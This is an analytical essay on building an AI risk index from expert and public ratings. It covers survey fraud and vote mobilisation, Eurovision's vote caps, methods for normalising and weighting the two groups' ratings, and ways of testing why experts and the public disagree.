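*Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* (Gurr, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when an Australian team ran a Delphi survey on foot care without such precautions. Anyone with the link could answer the first round. The team expected about 60 responses and had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and most of the new answers looked AI-generated. Some were harder to identify because they were well written and came with local postcodes and internet addresses. The team closed the survey, and two researchers separately read and classified every response while a third settled their disagreements. For the later rounds, the team sent each participant a personal link.

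The attraction was apparently a $20 gift card for people who finished all three rounds. An open vote that pays nothing avoids that kind of fraud and is left with people who care about the result. Compilers can also vary their checks from month to month, as Zhang and colleagues advise, because the agent that escaped detection had access to the tests. They should try each check on real people first. Some of the 12 tests wrongly flagged more than 16% of the humans, and using those tests would have removed more honest answers than false ones on most of the platforms.

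### Eurovision merges juries with a public vote

The Eurovision Song Contest adds expert scores to those of an open vote, as a combined index would. In each country, a jury of music professionals awards half of the points and viewers award the other half by phone, text message or app, as The National (2026) explains. Viewers can vote more than once.

In the 2025 Eurovision Song Contest, Israel received 60 points from the juries and 297 from the public, according to ESCToday. It won the public vote and came second overall. Several broadcasters complained that the Israeli state had promoted its entry to viewers abroad. The organiser, the European Broadcasting Union, said it had checked and found no fraud, and contest director Martin Green called the outcome a "valid and robust result". Slovenia's broadcaster led a call for a detailed report on the 2024 and 2025 votes, but The Conversation (2026)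 reports that members received only a summary.

For 2026 the organiser cut the maximum number of votes per payment method from 20 to 10, enlarged the juries and brought them back into the semi-finals. Suppose the most popular song in a country gets 10,000 votes from casual viewers who vote once each. Under the old cap, 501 determined supporters of another song could beat it. Under the new one they need 1,001, and with one vote per person they would need 10,001. The lower cap therefore still lets a small group outvote a much larger one. A risk index has no reason to allow anyone more than one vote per harm.

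Broadcasters from Iceland, Ireland, the Netherlands, Slovenia and Spain boycotted the 2026 Eurovision Song Contest over Israel's participation. The Algemeiner's *Bulgaria Wins Eurovision Song Contest, Israel Comes Second Again* (2026) reports that the organisers formally warned Israel's broadcaster about a week before the final. The National says the warning was for courting votes too aggressively. Bulgaria won with 516 points, ahead of Israel with 343 and Romania with 296, according to Euronews (2026). Israel had been eighth after the juries' votes. It received 123 points from the juries and 220 from the public, according to Israel National News (2026).

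Israel's public score was 77 points lower than the year before. The new cap may have contributed, but the song was different and five countries had dropped out, so the size of its effect is unknown. *Eurovision 2026* (2026) notes that Bulgaria came first with both the juries and the public, so the balance between them did not decide the winner this time.

The criticism continued anyway. ESCToday wrote of a "growing collapse of trust" in the public vote but acknowledged that nothing proved any votes illegitimate. It cited a New York Times investigation that traced coordinated promotion of Israel's entries over several years and found no evidence of bots or covert technical manipulation. An essay on the Oxford University Press blog (2026) accused Israel's foreign ministry of using its campaigns to manipulate the public vote.

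### Lawful votes that still mislead

The Eurovision organiser and its critics were partly addressing different problems. The organiser responded to concerns about fraud, in which one person poses as many or a program poses as a person. The critics mainly objected to mobilisation, in which real people vote within the rules because somebody has urged them to. Identity checks stop much of the fraud, but they don't prevent mobilisation.

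Mobilisation can also do more damage. Suppose a campaign group asks its 50,000 subscribers to rate one harm, and 2% respond, all sincerely giving it a 10. Those 1,000 genuine votes lift the average in the earlier example from 6.5 to 7.67. An AI company could lower a rating in the same way by writing to its staff and customers.

Whether organised voting is wrong depends on what the vote is for. Persuading people to turn out is a normal part of an election, and a viewer who votes for a song out of sympathy with a country has still expressed a preference. But an index of how worried the public is also covers people who didn't vote, and the turnout of a well-organised group is no evidence of how worried those people are. Organised voting is much less objectionable if the index presents the result only as the views of those who chose to vote.

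Compilers would struggle to enforce a ban on campaigns, or to distinguish a campaign from a person sharing a link with friends. It is more practical to show where votes came from. Compilers can use a separate link for each place where they advertise the vote, ask people how they heard about it, and publish the average for each source. If subscribers to one newsletter average 9.8 and everyone else averages 6.5, readers can judge whether a campaign affected the result. Some voters will lie about how they heard about the vote, but most have little reason to. Publishing the anonymised votes as well as a summary would also spare compilers a dispute like the one Slovenia had with Eurovision's organiser.

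### Checking the vote against a sample

A small representative survey can show when an open vote is skewed, but not whether fraud, a campaign or ordinary self-selection skewed it. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2.1, as in the divided set above, a random sample of 400 people measures the average to within about ±0.21. If the sample average were 6.5, an open vote of 6.82 would fall outside that margin. With 40 harms, though, about two gaps would exceed the margin by chance alone, so it is better to investigate only the larger ones.

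The sample allows compilers to limit how far the open vote can move the index. One way is to give the vote a small weight. If it is the whole public rating, 59 false votes of 10 raise that rating by 0.1, as before. If the vote and the survey each count for half, as juries and viewers do in Eurovision, the same rise takes 122 false votes. If the vote counts for a tenth, the number is 800. Another way is to let the vote shift the survey's figure by at most 0.2 points in either direction, however many votes come in. Compilers should announce the rule before voting starts, or they will seem to have chosen it because they disliked the result.

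Either rule also limits the influence of honest voters. If an AI system causes a disaster, the open vote will reflect the public's alarm within days, but a tight limit will keep most of that change out of the index until the next survey. Some visitors will reasonably ask why they should vote if their votes hardly count.

Once compilers have a sample they trust enough to correct the open vote, the sample is the better measure of public opinion, and the vote adds little to the score. The vote is more useful for finding harms missing from the list. One voter's description of a new kind of fraud is valuable even if nobody else mentions it, and a moderator can dismiss a bogus suggestion in a few minutes.

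## Putting both sets of ratings on one scale and combining them

Once compilers have an expert rating and a public rating for every harm, they have to combine each pair into a single number. The standard guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The OECD still follows it when building composite indexes. Compilers first normalise the ratings, which means converting them to a common scale, because the two groups may have used different scales or used the same scale differently. They then set a weight for each group and choose a formula to combine the two ratings.

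Each step has several defensible options, which can produce different rankings from the same data. In this invented example, experts and the public both rated four harms from 1 to 10.

| Harm | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| Job loss | 5.0 | 8.5 |
| False information | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| Discrimination | 3.0 | 6.5 |

The simplest index is the average of the two columns. Cyberattacks rank first (7.5), followed by false information (7.0), job loss (6.75) and discrimination (4.75).

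### The formulas

A z-score shows how far a rating is from its group's mean, measured in standard deviations:

z = (rating − group's mean) / group's standard deviation

The experts' ratings have a mean of 5.625 and a standard deviation of 1.85, so cyberattacks score (8.0 − 5.625) / 1.85 = 1.28. The public's ratings have a mean of 7.375 and a standard deviation of 0.74, so cyberattacks score −0.51. The average of the two scores is 0.39.

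Min-max scaling gives a group's lowest-rated harm a 0 and its highest-rated harm a 1:

s = (rating − group's lowest) / (group's highest − group's lowest)

The experts' ratings run from 3 to 8, so their rating of 5 for job loss becomes (5 − 3) / (8 − 3) = 0.4. The public's rating for job loss becomes 1.

Ranking replaces each rating with its position in the group's order. Compilers add the positions, and the harm with the lowest total comes first.

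The merging formula is usually an arithmetic or a geometric mean. If E and P are the normalised expert and public scores and w is the experts' weight, these are

arithmetic mean = w × E + (1 − w) × P

geometric mean = E^w × P^(1−w)

With equal weights, the geometric mean is the square root of E × P. It doesn't work with z-scores, because some of them are negative.

| Method, with equal weights | Cyberattacks | Job loss | False information | Discrimination |
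|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of raw ratings | 7.50 | 6.75 | 7.00 | 4.75 |
| Average of z-scores | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.32 | −1.30 |
| Average of min-max scores | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Sum of ranks (lowest comes first) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Geometric mean of min-max scores | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0 |

Discrimination ranks last under every method. Cyberattacks rank first, second or third depending on the method, and job loss moves from third to first once the compilers normalise the ratings.

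### The wider spread decides the order

The experts rate cyberattacks 3 points above job loss, and the public rates job loss 1.5 points above cyberattacks. The experts' gap is larger, so cyberattacks rank higher in the raw average. But the public's ratings span only 2 points in total, so 1.5 points is a large gap within that range. In standard deviations, the experts' gap is 1.62 and the public's is 2.03, so job loss ranks higher when compilers use z-scores.

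In a raw average, then, the group whose ratings are more spread out has more say over the order, even if both groups have the same weight. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, illustrate this with a university dean who averages scores for publications, teaching and administration. The three scores are uncorrelated, but publications have a variance of 7 and the others a variance of 1. Publications then account for 78% of the variation in the final score, and the other two for 11% each. (The paper prints 1.6% for each of the other two, but its own formula gives 11%.)

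Their measure of a component's influence is the share of the index's variance that would disappear, on average, if that component were held constant. When the component and the index are linearly related, this share is the squared correlation between them. For the raw average of the four harms, the experts' influence is 88% and the public's is 24%. These add up to more than 100% because the two groups' ratings are slightly correlated. With z-scores, each group's influence is 57%.

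For these harms, standardising the ratings (turning them into z-scores) and weighting the two groups equally produces the same ranking as keeping the raw ratings and giving the public a weight of 71%. Many people who would object to a 71–29 split in the public's favour would probably accept equally weighted standardised ratings without noticing that the result is the same.

Standardising gives two equally weighted groups equal influence, but it doesn't always do so for three components. Suppose compilers standardise an expert rating, a survey rating and an open-vote rating, and give each a third of the weight. If the survey and vote ratings have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with the expert rating, the expert rating has an influence of 23% and each public rating has an influence of 66%. Paruolo and colleagues calculate the same figures for the dean when teaching and administration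 are correlated. Compilers can avoid the problem by merging the survey and vote into one public rating before adding the expert rating.

When components are correlated, their weights can also have little effect on their relative influence. In the 2009 Human Development Index, the weights ranged from 11% to 33%, but Paruolo and colleagues found that all four components had about the same influence because countries that did well on one tended to do well on the others. For four of the five indexes they tried to correct, no set of positive weights would have given the components their stated importance. The same can happen when experts and the public largely agree. If their ratings have a correlation of 0.8, a 70–30 split gives the favoured group only about 20% more influence than the other.

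### When a narrow scale should stay narrow

Standardising assumes that the two groups' ratings differ in spread only because the groups use the scale differently. If the scale has defined levels, so that an 8 means the same number of deaths to everyone, a narrow spread may instead mean that the public believes the four harms are about equally bad. Stretching its ratings to match the experts' would then make the public seem to have strong preferences that it doesn't have.

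On a scale without defined levels, a narrow spread is harder to interpret. Some respondents give every harm the top mark, which pulls the averages together. Disagreement can also do this. If half the public gives cyberattacks a 9 and job loss a 6, and the other half does the reverse, both harms average 7.5, although everyone sees a large difference between them. Compilers could standardise each person's answers before averaging to remove differences in how people use the scale. But someone who gives every harm a 10 has a standard deviation of zero, so their z-scores are undefined and the compilers have to leave their answers out.

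Standardising also enlarges errors. In the example, an error of 0.1 in a public rating counts 2.5 times as much as the same error in an expert rating. The worst case is when the public sees no difference between the harms. A survey of 400 people would still produce small random gaps, since each average has a margin of error of about ±0.2, and z-scores would make these gaps look as large as the experts' real differences. Before standardising, compilers should therefore check that the gaps between public ratings are well above the margin of error. If they aren't, it is better to report that the survey found no clear order in the public's ratings.

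Fake votes gain influence in the same way. Suppose the public ratings come from an open vote with 2,000 votes per harm. Moving false information from second place to first in the raw ranking would take more than 1,300 fake votes with a rating of 10. Moving cyberattacks from second to first in the z-score ranking would take about 260.

Normalised scores also depend on which other harms are on the list. Suppose the compilers add a fifth harm, AI-written spam, which the experts rate 2.5 and the public rates 2.0. The public's standard deviation triples to 2.25, while the experts' rises only to 2.07. Cyberattacks now have the highest z-score (0.88), followed by false information (0.63) and job loss (0.49), although the ratings of those harms haven't changed. Min-max scores change in the same way. An annual index can limit this problem by reusing the first edition's means and standard deviations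 in later editions, as the OECD handbook suggests for comparisons over time. New harms then don't change the scale, though it still depends on the original list.

Estimates in deaths or dollars need an extra step, because a few very large figures dominate them. If experts expect four harms to kill 10, 1,000, 100,000 and 10 million people, min-max scaling gives the third harm a score of 0.01, barely above the first harm's 0. Taking logarithms first gives the four harms scores of 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. But a jump from 10 deaths to 1,000 then counts as much as a jump from 100,000 to 10 million. Logarithms make the scores easier to read, but compilers who care about the expected number of deaths shouldn't average the logarithmic scores.

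### Keeping only the order

Ranks avoid many of these problems, since they stay the same however a group stretches or squeezes the scale. But they treat every step in the order as equally large. The experts' gap of 1.5 points between cyberattacks and false information counts the same as the public's gap of 0.5 points between those two harms. As a result, three harms tie in the example. Cyberattacks rank first with experts and third with the public, job loss ranks third with experts and first with the public, and false information ranks second with both.

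A small number of false votes often doesn't change the ranks. Two hundred false votes of 10 raise the public's rating of cyberattacks from 7.0 to 7.27, which still ranks third. But just over 400 raise it above the rating for false information, and cyberattacks alone then rank first in the index.

When compilers add up ranks, dropping one harm can also change the order of the others. In the handbook's example, seven indicators rank four countries, and a country gets 3 points for each first place, 2 for each second and 1 for each third. Country a wins with 13 points, ahead of b (12), c (11) and d (6). If the compilers remove d and recount with 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, the order of the other three reverses, and c wins with 8 points, ahead of b (7) and a (6).

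The handbook's alternative, which goes back to the 18th-century mathematician Condorcet, compares two countries at a time and counts the indicators on which each scores better. Paruolo and colleagues also suggest this method, because the weights then measure importance. It makes little sense with only two groups. If experts and the public have equal weight, every pair of harms they disagree on is a tie. Otherwise, the group with more weight decides all of those pairs, even if it has only 51% of the weight.

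*AI Harmonics*, the index that scores harms from reported incidents, also relies on order, so users only put the severity levels in order. The paper points out that curators of incident databases often give the same incident different severity ratings, so exact numbers would overstate what anyone knows. For each type of harm, the method then calculates how incidents are distributed over the levels, using a relative of the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality. Political and physical harms scored highest. The ranking of harms changed little when the researchers reordered the levels or added errors to the data.

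They also compared their results with the Criticality Index, a measure from cybersecurity based on the average rank of the incidents. This comparison is weak evidence because the two measures could hardly have disagreed. The paper explains that for ordered data, each is a linear transformation of the other.

The method ignores the size of the differences between levels. Suppose that level 1 is an inconvenience, level 2 an injury and level 3 a death. One type of harm has 100 incidents at level 2, and another has 50 at level 1 and 50 at level 3. The average rank is 2 for both, although most people would consider 50 deaths far worse than 100 injuries. Averaging the ranks treats the step from inconvenience to injury as being as large as the step from injury to death, but users no longer see this assumption. If compilers can get rough estimates of how much worse one level is than another, it seems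 better to use them and show how much the result depends on them.

### How much each group should count

The OECD handbook calls weights "essentially value judgements" and points out that equal weights are a choice too. Equal weights, as in Eurovision, are easy to explain and hard for either group to call unfair. They are a reasonable default when nobody has a good argument for another number, but the top rank can be sensitive to small changes in them. In the four-harm example, with z-scores or min-max scores and an arithmetic mean, job loss ranks first at equal weights and stays first until the experts' weight passes 55%, while cyberattacks rank first from 56%.

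Weighting by sample size is the same as pooling all the respondents. If 100 experts and 2,000 members of the public take part, the experts' weight is under 5%, and the raw average ranks the harms exactly as the public does. In this example, any expert weight below 25% gives that ranking. Sample size would be a sensible basis for weights if everyone were estimating the same quantity and made only random errors, because averaging reduces these errors as the sample grows. But experts and the public also differ in what they know and what they stand to lose, and larger samples don't remove those differences. Pooling also makes the weights depend on survey size, so doubling the public survey to make it more precise would nearly halve the experts' influence.

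Compilers could instead weight each group by its measured accuracy. If the two groups' forecasts are unbiased and their errors are unrelated, the most accurate combination weights each group by 1 divided by its average squared error. A group whose average squared error is half the other's gets two thirds of the weight. Specialists forecast far better than the educated public in the 2022 tournament, so this rule would give experts most of the weight on likelihood. Compilers can't use it to decide whether job loss is worse than discrimination, because there is no correct answer to compare the ratings with.

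Accuracy weights should also vary from harm to harm, since experts have a better record on fraud than on events that have never happened. Compilers who vary the weights have to normalise the ratings first. In the example, the public's raw ratings average 1.75 points higher than the experts', so any harm on which the public had more weight would tend to rise in the index for that reason alone.

If the weight is a value judgment, a body with the authority to make that judgment could set it, such as a parliamentary committee or the board of the regulator that will use the index. For sustainable development indexes, the handbook similarly proposes that experts divide a budget of 100 points among indicators in their field, but that ordinary voters decide how much weight the economy gets relative to the environment.

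Asking both groups to divide 100 points between themselves is less straightforward. Suppose the experts give their own group 75 points on average, while the public gives the experts 40. To combine these answers, compilers need to know how much each group counts, which is what they were trying to find out. One weight is consistent with itself:

w = 0.75 × w + 0.40 × (1 − w), so w ≈ 0.62

When the experts have 62% of the say over the weights, their own weight comes out at 62%. But under this formula, a group can raise its weight by giving itself more points. If the experts had given themselves 95 points, their weight would have risen to 89%. It would be better for an outside body to set the weights and announce them before the ratings come in, when nobody knows which harm will rank higher as a result.

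### Letting readers choose the weights

The OECD's *Better Life Index*, which compares well-being across countries, lets its users set the weights. They rate 11 dimensions of life, such as "work" or "knowledge and skills", from 0 (not important) to 10 (very important). Each rating starts at 5, and a dimension's weight is its rating divided by the sum of all 11. If a user raises "knowledge and skills" to 10 and leaves the other ten at 5, it gets a weight of 10/60, or 16.7%, and each of the others gets 8.3%.

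An AI risk index needs only one slider, running from "public only" to "experts only", to let readers set the weights. With averaged z-scores for the four harms, job loss would rank first until the expert weight reached about 56%, and cyberattacks would rank first from there on. Discrimination would rank last at every setting. Many readers would learn more from the slider than from a single ranking, because it shows which results depend on the weights.

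A slider also lets interested parties choose the setting that suits them. A company that sells security software could quote the ranking from the experts' end of the slider, while a trade union could quote the one from the public's end, and both could truthfully say that their ranking came from the index. Most visitors will probably leave the slider at its default setting, so compilers still have to justify that default.

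Compilers also cannot treat readers' settings as the public's view of what the weights should be. In *What matters the most to people?*, Balestra, Boarini and Tosetto (2018) analysed the weights that about 130,000 users of the Better Life Index had chosen to share, by which time the site had received more than eight million visits. Users in OECD countries gave the most weight to health, education and life satisfaction. Men cared more than women about income, and women cared more about community and work-life balance.

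Balestra and colleagues also found that, among users who completed a longer questionnaire, those who were more satisfied with a part of their life gave it more weight. This held for most dimensions. Satisfaction may make people value something more, or people may put more effort into what they value and so become more satisfied with it. Either way, the weights partly reflect the circumstances of the people who chose to share them, so averaging them would bring back the self-selection of an open vote, in the weights instead of the ratings.

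### When only one group is worried

Any average allows compensation, meaning that a high score from one group makes up for a low score from the other. In the OECD handbook's example, one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and another scores 6 on each. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. The Human Development Index switched to a geometric mean in 2010 so that a high income could no longer fully make up for poor health.

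The geometric mean also explains the last row of the table of methods. False information has min-max scores of 0.7 from the experts and 0.5 from the public, while cyberattacks have 1 and 0.25. Their arithmetic means are nearly the same, but false information has the higher geometric mean because the two groups' scores for it are closer together. It ranks first under the geometric mean if the experts' weight is between 56% and 66%. Under the arithmetic mean, one of the other two harms always ranks above it, whatever the weights.

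The geometric mean is usually wrong for a risk index, though it may appeal to compilers who want a compromise. High scores are the warning in a risk index, and the geometric mean lowers one group's high score when the other group isn't worried. It suits a development index better, because low scores are the problem there and it keeps high scores from hiding them.

With min-max scores, the geometric mean can cancel one group's warning completely, because the harm the other group rates lowest gets a 0, and a single 0 makes the mean 0. In the 1980s this formula would have given global warming the lowest possible score because the public ranked it last, even though the EPA's staff considered it a high risk to ecosystems.

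Compilers can avoid zeros by starting the scale at 10 instead of 0, but the starting point is arbitrary and can affect the ranking. The handbook shows a similar problem in an example that divides temperature and humidity by their respective highest values, then combines them. One country's score rises slightly from one year to the next if the temperatures are in Celsius, but falls slightly if they are in Fahrenheit.

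Taking the higher of the two normalised scores suits warnings better. With min-max scores, cyberattacks and job loss then tie for first place with a score of 1, followed by false information with 0.7. Under this rule, global warming would have ranked near the top in the 1980s. A company that flooded an open vote with low ratings couldn't push a harm's combined score below the experts' score, though campaigners could still raise it with high ratings.

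Taking the higher of the two groups' ratings gives a number that is too high on average, because both ratings are uncertain. If both groups' true rating is 7.0 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.25, the higher estimate averages 7.14. This method also puts more risks near the top of the list. AXA's expert and public top tens for 2025 contained 14 different risks, all of which would have been candidates for a combined top ten.

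Compilers can also keep the average and add a threshold. Mushkani's *Measuring What Matters* describes an index of how far people affected by AI can influence its developers. The index averages four equally weighted areas, including transparency and accountability. For decisions about buying AI systems, Mushkani recommends also requiring a minimum score in each area, so that excellent documentation can't make up for a lack of accountability. An index of harms would instead need an upper threshold that triggers a warning. If compilers flagged every harm that either group rated 8 or higher, cyberattacks and job loss would both be flagged, whatever their averages. This rule only makes sense if an 8 means the same thing to both groups.

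### Reserving places on the list

Compilers who need only a list of priorities can avoid most of these calculations by letting each group fill some of the places on it. OWASP, a software security nonprofit, does something similar in its top ten list of weaknesses that attackers can exploit in web applications. For the 2025 edition, *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), it gathered test results from more than 2.8 million applications. It chose eight of the ten categories from these data and the other two from a survey of people who build and protect software.

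OWASP reserves the two places because test data describe the past. Researchers first have to discover a weakness, then develop a test for it and build that test into automated tools, which can take years. Some weaknesses may never be testable at scale. In 2025, survey respondents voted security logging and alerting failures onto the list, where they ranked ninth. Respondents also overwhelmingly named software supply chain failures, such as compromised third-party code, as a top concern. These ranked third, although they were the least common category in the data. OWASP thinks the count is low because they are hard to test for. Known weaknesses of this type also had the highest average scores for how easily attackers could exploit them and how much damage they could do.

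The list's rule would suit an AI risk index, although the survey's respondents were practitioners rather than members of the public. From a list of forty harms, the compilers could take the experts' top eight and then add the two that the public rates highest among the rest. They wouldn't have to compare an expert's 8.0 with the public's 8.5, so neither the spread of the ratings nor the addition of a trivial harm such as AI-written spam would affect the selection. A harm that worries the public could enter the index even if every expert dismissed it.

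The rule produces a list without scores, so a regulator who can tackle only three of the ten harms still has to choose among them. It also gives campaigners a clear target, because they need only get one harm into the public's two places. The number of reserved places also acts as a weight. With two places out of ten, the public can add harms that the experts overlooked but can't remove any of the experts' top eight.

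## Working out why the two groups disagree

A regulator who sees only a combined score of 6.75 can't tell that experts said 5.0 and the public said 8.5, or what to do about the difference. If the public rates a harm higher because people lack a fact, the regulator can publish it, but publishing facts will achieve little if people rate the harm higher because they would suffer it and the experts wouldn't. Compilers should therefore treat the gap as a finding and try to explain it.

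The four invented harms from the previous section show where to start.

| Harm | Experts | Public | Gap | Gap minus 1.75 | Gap between z-scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 8.0 | 7.0 | −1.0 | −2.75 | −1.79 |
| Job loss | 5.0 | 8.5 | +3.5 | +1.75 | +1.86 |
| False information | 6.5 | 7.5 | +1.0 | −0.75 | −0.30 |
| Discrimination | 3.0 | 6.5 | +3.5 | +1.75 | +0.24 |

The public's ratings are 1.75 points higher on average. This may only be because lay raters write 7 where experts write 5 for a harm that both consider moderately bad. That habit would raise all four public ratings equally, so it can't explain why the public rates job loss so much higher than experts do but rates cyberattacks lower. Subtracting 1.75 from each gap leaves the part that needs another explanation.

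Even then, the gap on discrimination may not need explaining. It nearly disappears when z-scores also remove the difference in spread, while the gaps on job loss and cyberattacks remain large. But the public's narrower spread may reflect what people actually think, and so may the 1.75, if people find AI more dangerous in general than experts do. The ratings alone aren't enough to tell in either case.

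### Eight causes and how to test for them

| Possible cause of a gap | Test | What to do if the test confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Different use of the scale | Have both groups rate the same described cases | Convert the ratings to a common scale |
| Different meanings of the question | Ask about likelihood and severity separately | Reword the item and ask again |
| Different information | Give a random half of lay raters the experts' facts | Publish the facts, and rely more on experts for likelihood |
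| Different values | Ask both groups to choose between outcomes, with the facts fixed | Keep the gap, and let the public's priorities count |
| Different exposure to the harm | Compare lay raters who face the harm with those who don't | Report who bears the harm, and consider protecting them |
| Different trust in those who manage the harm | Tell a random half of each group to assume independent inspection | Improve the oversight |
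| Experts' interests | Compare industry experts with independent ones | Report the two separately |
| Different demographics | Reweight experts to match the public's age and sex | Recruit a broader panel |

A gap can have several of these causes at once. Running every test on forty harms would mean 320 tests, and at the usual 5% threshold about 16 would come out positive by chance even if none of the causes were present. It makes more sense to pick the three or four largest gaps and choose the tests for each before looking at the results.

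### Rating the same cases

Political scientists have a method for testing whether two groups use a scale differently. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting their government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexican respondents, although Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party in a free election.

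Respondents also rated five imaginary people who lacked clean drinking water. One extreme was a woman whose neighbours were backing an opposition candidate who was about to win, and the other was a man who couldn't vote and suffered in silence. Researchers call such descriptions anchoring vignettes. Since everyone reads about the same people, differences between respondents' ratings should come from how they use the scale.

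King and colleagues then replaced each respondent's answer about themselves with its position among that respondent's own vignette ratings. The new score is 1 if the answer is below the lowest rating, 2 if it equals the lowest, 3 if it falls between the two lowest, and so on, up to 11 if it is above all five. This reversed the order of the two countries. About 40% of the Chinese respondents had placed themselves below the man who suffered in silence.

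Both groups could rate three industrial accidents on the same severity scale as the AI harms. Suppose one accident sends 20 people to hospital, one kills 20 and one kills 2,000. Experts rate them 2, 5 and 8 on average, and the public rates them 4, 7 and 9. The public's 8.5 for job loss is three quarters of the way between its ratings for the second and third accidents. The same position between the experts' ratings for those accidents is 7.25.

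| Harm | Experts | Public, converted to the experts' scale | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 8.0 | 5.0 | −3.0 |
| Job loss | 5.0 | 7.25 | +2.25 |
| False information | 6.5 | 5.75 | −0.75 |
| Discrimination | 3.0 | 4.5 | +1.5 |

The remaining gaps add up to zero, so in this case scale use accounted for the whole average difference of 1.75. It did not account for the gap on discrimination, which the z-scores had nearly removed. If both groups had given the accidents the same ratings, the conversion would have changed nothing and the 1.75 would be a real difference of opinion. (A proper analysis converts each person's answers before averaging them.)

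The method relies on two assumptions. Response consistency means people use the scale the same way for the vignettes as for the question the researchers care about. A lay rater who judges an AI company more strictly than a chemical plant would violate it. Vignette equivalence means everyone sees the same level of harm in a vignette. An engineer who reads about a hacked power grid may picture backup generators that other people don't know about, so the vignettes should describe outcomes and leave out the technology.

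Both assumptions can fail. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior* tested them on people aged 50 and over in eight African and Asian countries and found violations between countries, driven by age, sex and education. An expert panel usually differs from the public on all three. *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes* describes mixed results for written vignettes and says they make surveys longer and harder to answer. Compilers can limit the extra length by showing the vignettes to a random subsample of each group and estimating the correction with a statistical model that King and colleagues developed.

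Meeting one of the two assumptions can also make the other harder to meet. According to *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, a detailed description helps patients understand a vignette the same way, but makes it harder for them to identify with the person in it and so to rate that person as they rate themselves. This should matter less for an AI risk index, because nobody rates themselves.

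### What raters meant and what they knew

Someone who answers "how serious is this risk?" has to decide what makes a risk serious. Asking about likelihood and severity separately shows where the groups disagree. If they agree on both but still differ on the overall rating, they have combined the two differently. For example, experts may have multiplied them while the public thought about the worst case. Compilers can remove this gap by applying one formula to both groups' answers. A gap in severity suggests that the groups differ in their values or exposure to the risk, while a gap in likelihood suggests that they have different information. A gap in likelihood can also come from distrust, since people who think a company is careless will expect more accidents.

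To test whether the groups disagree because they have different information, compilers can give a random half of the lay raters the facts that the experts used. With 500 people in each half and a standard deviation of 2.1 in individual ratings, the difference between the halves has a margin of error of about ±0.26 points. Suppose the informed half rates cyberattacks 8.5 instead of 7.0 and rates the other harms as before. If the 1.75 reflects scale use, the facts have closed 1.5 of the 2.75 points that needed explaining. The briefing should leave out the experts' own ratings, or the test will measure how far people defer to experts.

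More information doesn't always bring the public closer to the experts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the Harvard audience's median probability of an existential catastrophe rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and a two-sided conversation, moving even further from the AI researchers' median of 5%. The people who knew least about the subject beforehand changed their answers the most, which could mean that they learned something or that newcomers are easier to persuade. An evening built around one speaker's argument also differs from a sheet of facts. Deliberative polls, which present competing arguments, moved opinions about chatbots in both directions.

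### What people notice about generative AI

A public rating is easier to interpret if compilers know what people had in mind. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 people in the United States about a fictional chatbot called Waso. Each participant read one of 24 scenarios, such as a cook asking for a recipe for a friend with a nut allergy. Most scenarios were modelled on real incidents. Half the participants read only what the chatbot was for and said what might go wrong. The others also read what did go wrong and said how likely it was.

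In the answers about what might go wrong, 28% mentioned poor output and 27% mentioned made-up information. Very few mentioned malicious use or the way developers collect data, though both are common in reported incidents. Li and colleagues think people notice the failures they run into themselves. Most participants (93%) used generative AI, and the few who didn't were more likely to bring up data collection, including one who called the technology a product of theft.

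The design may also have hidden some awareness of malicious use, because most scenarios asked participants to imagine themselves as the user, and few people imagine themselves committing a crime. Participants generally rated the failures they read about as likely, especially failures that come from how people use the system. All of the about 20 participants who read about students handing in AI-written essays called it very likely. People can therefore overlook a harm when asked for examples and still rate it as likely once they read a description of it.

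The question format also changed the answers. When Li and colleagues asked for general opinions about AI's impact, the most common worries were job losses (13% of answers), environmental damage (12%) and the loss of creativity or critical thinking (10%). The scenarios drew a much wider range of worries, including injury, financial loss and trouble at work or school. Participants also considered most of these risks likely, whereas people in an earlier survey that described risks in the abstract considered most of them unlikely. An index that showed scenarios to the public and abstract categories to experts could therefore create a gap between the two groups through the question format alone.

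An item that names a technical failure can also mean different things to different people. Two of the scenarios involved failures of common sense, but participants worried about false beliefs when the chatbot overlooked Kenya in a list of African countries and about injury when it put nuts in the recipe. Experts and the public could rate "reasoning errors in AI" very differently because they were thinking of different situations.

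### What worries Germans about AI in court

For *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) asked people to explain their concerns in their own words. The 488 German respondents, chosen to match the population by age, gender and education, read a story about a dispute between a tenant and a landlord. Both get legal advice from an AI system, fail to agree and go to court, where another AI system mediates without a human judge.

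Errors were the most common worry about both uses. For legal advice, the second most common was that the system might lack the relevant law or data, and the third was the lack of a human element, such as empathy or an understanding of someone's circumstances. For mediation, the lack of a human element came second. The story may have encouraged that answer by removing the judge from the courtroom, but people also raised it about legal advice, which nobody has to follow.

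Engineers can measure how often a legal AI system makes mistakes, and an expert might reasonably base a rating on that figure. If the error rate halves, the expert's rating should fall. A citizen who thinks a person should decide whether a family loses its home has much less reason to change their rating. The gap would then grow as the technology improved, even though the public knew about the improvement and understood it. Compilers can look for concerns like this citizen's by asking some of the lay raters to explain their ratings of the harms with the largest gaps.

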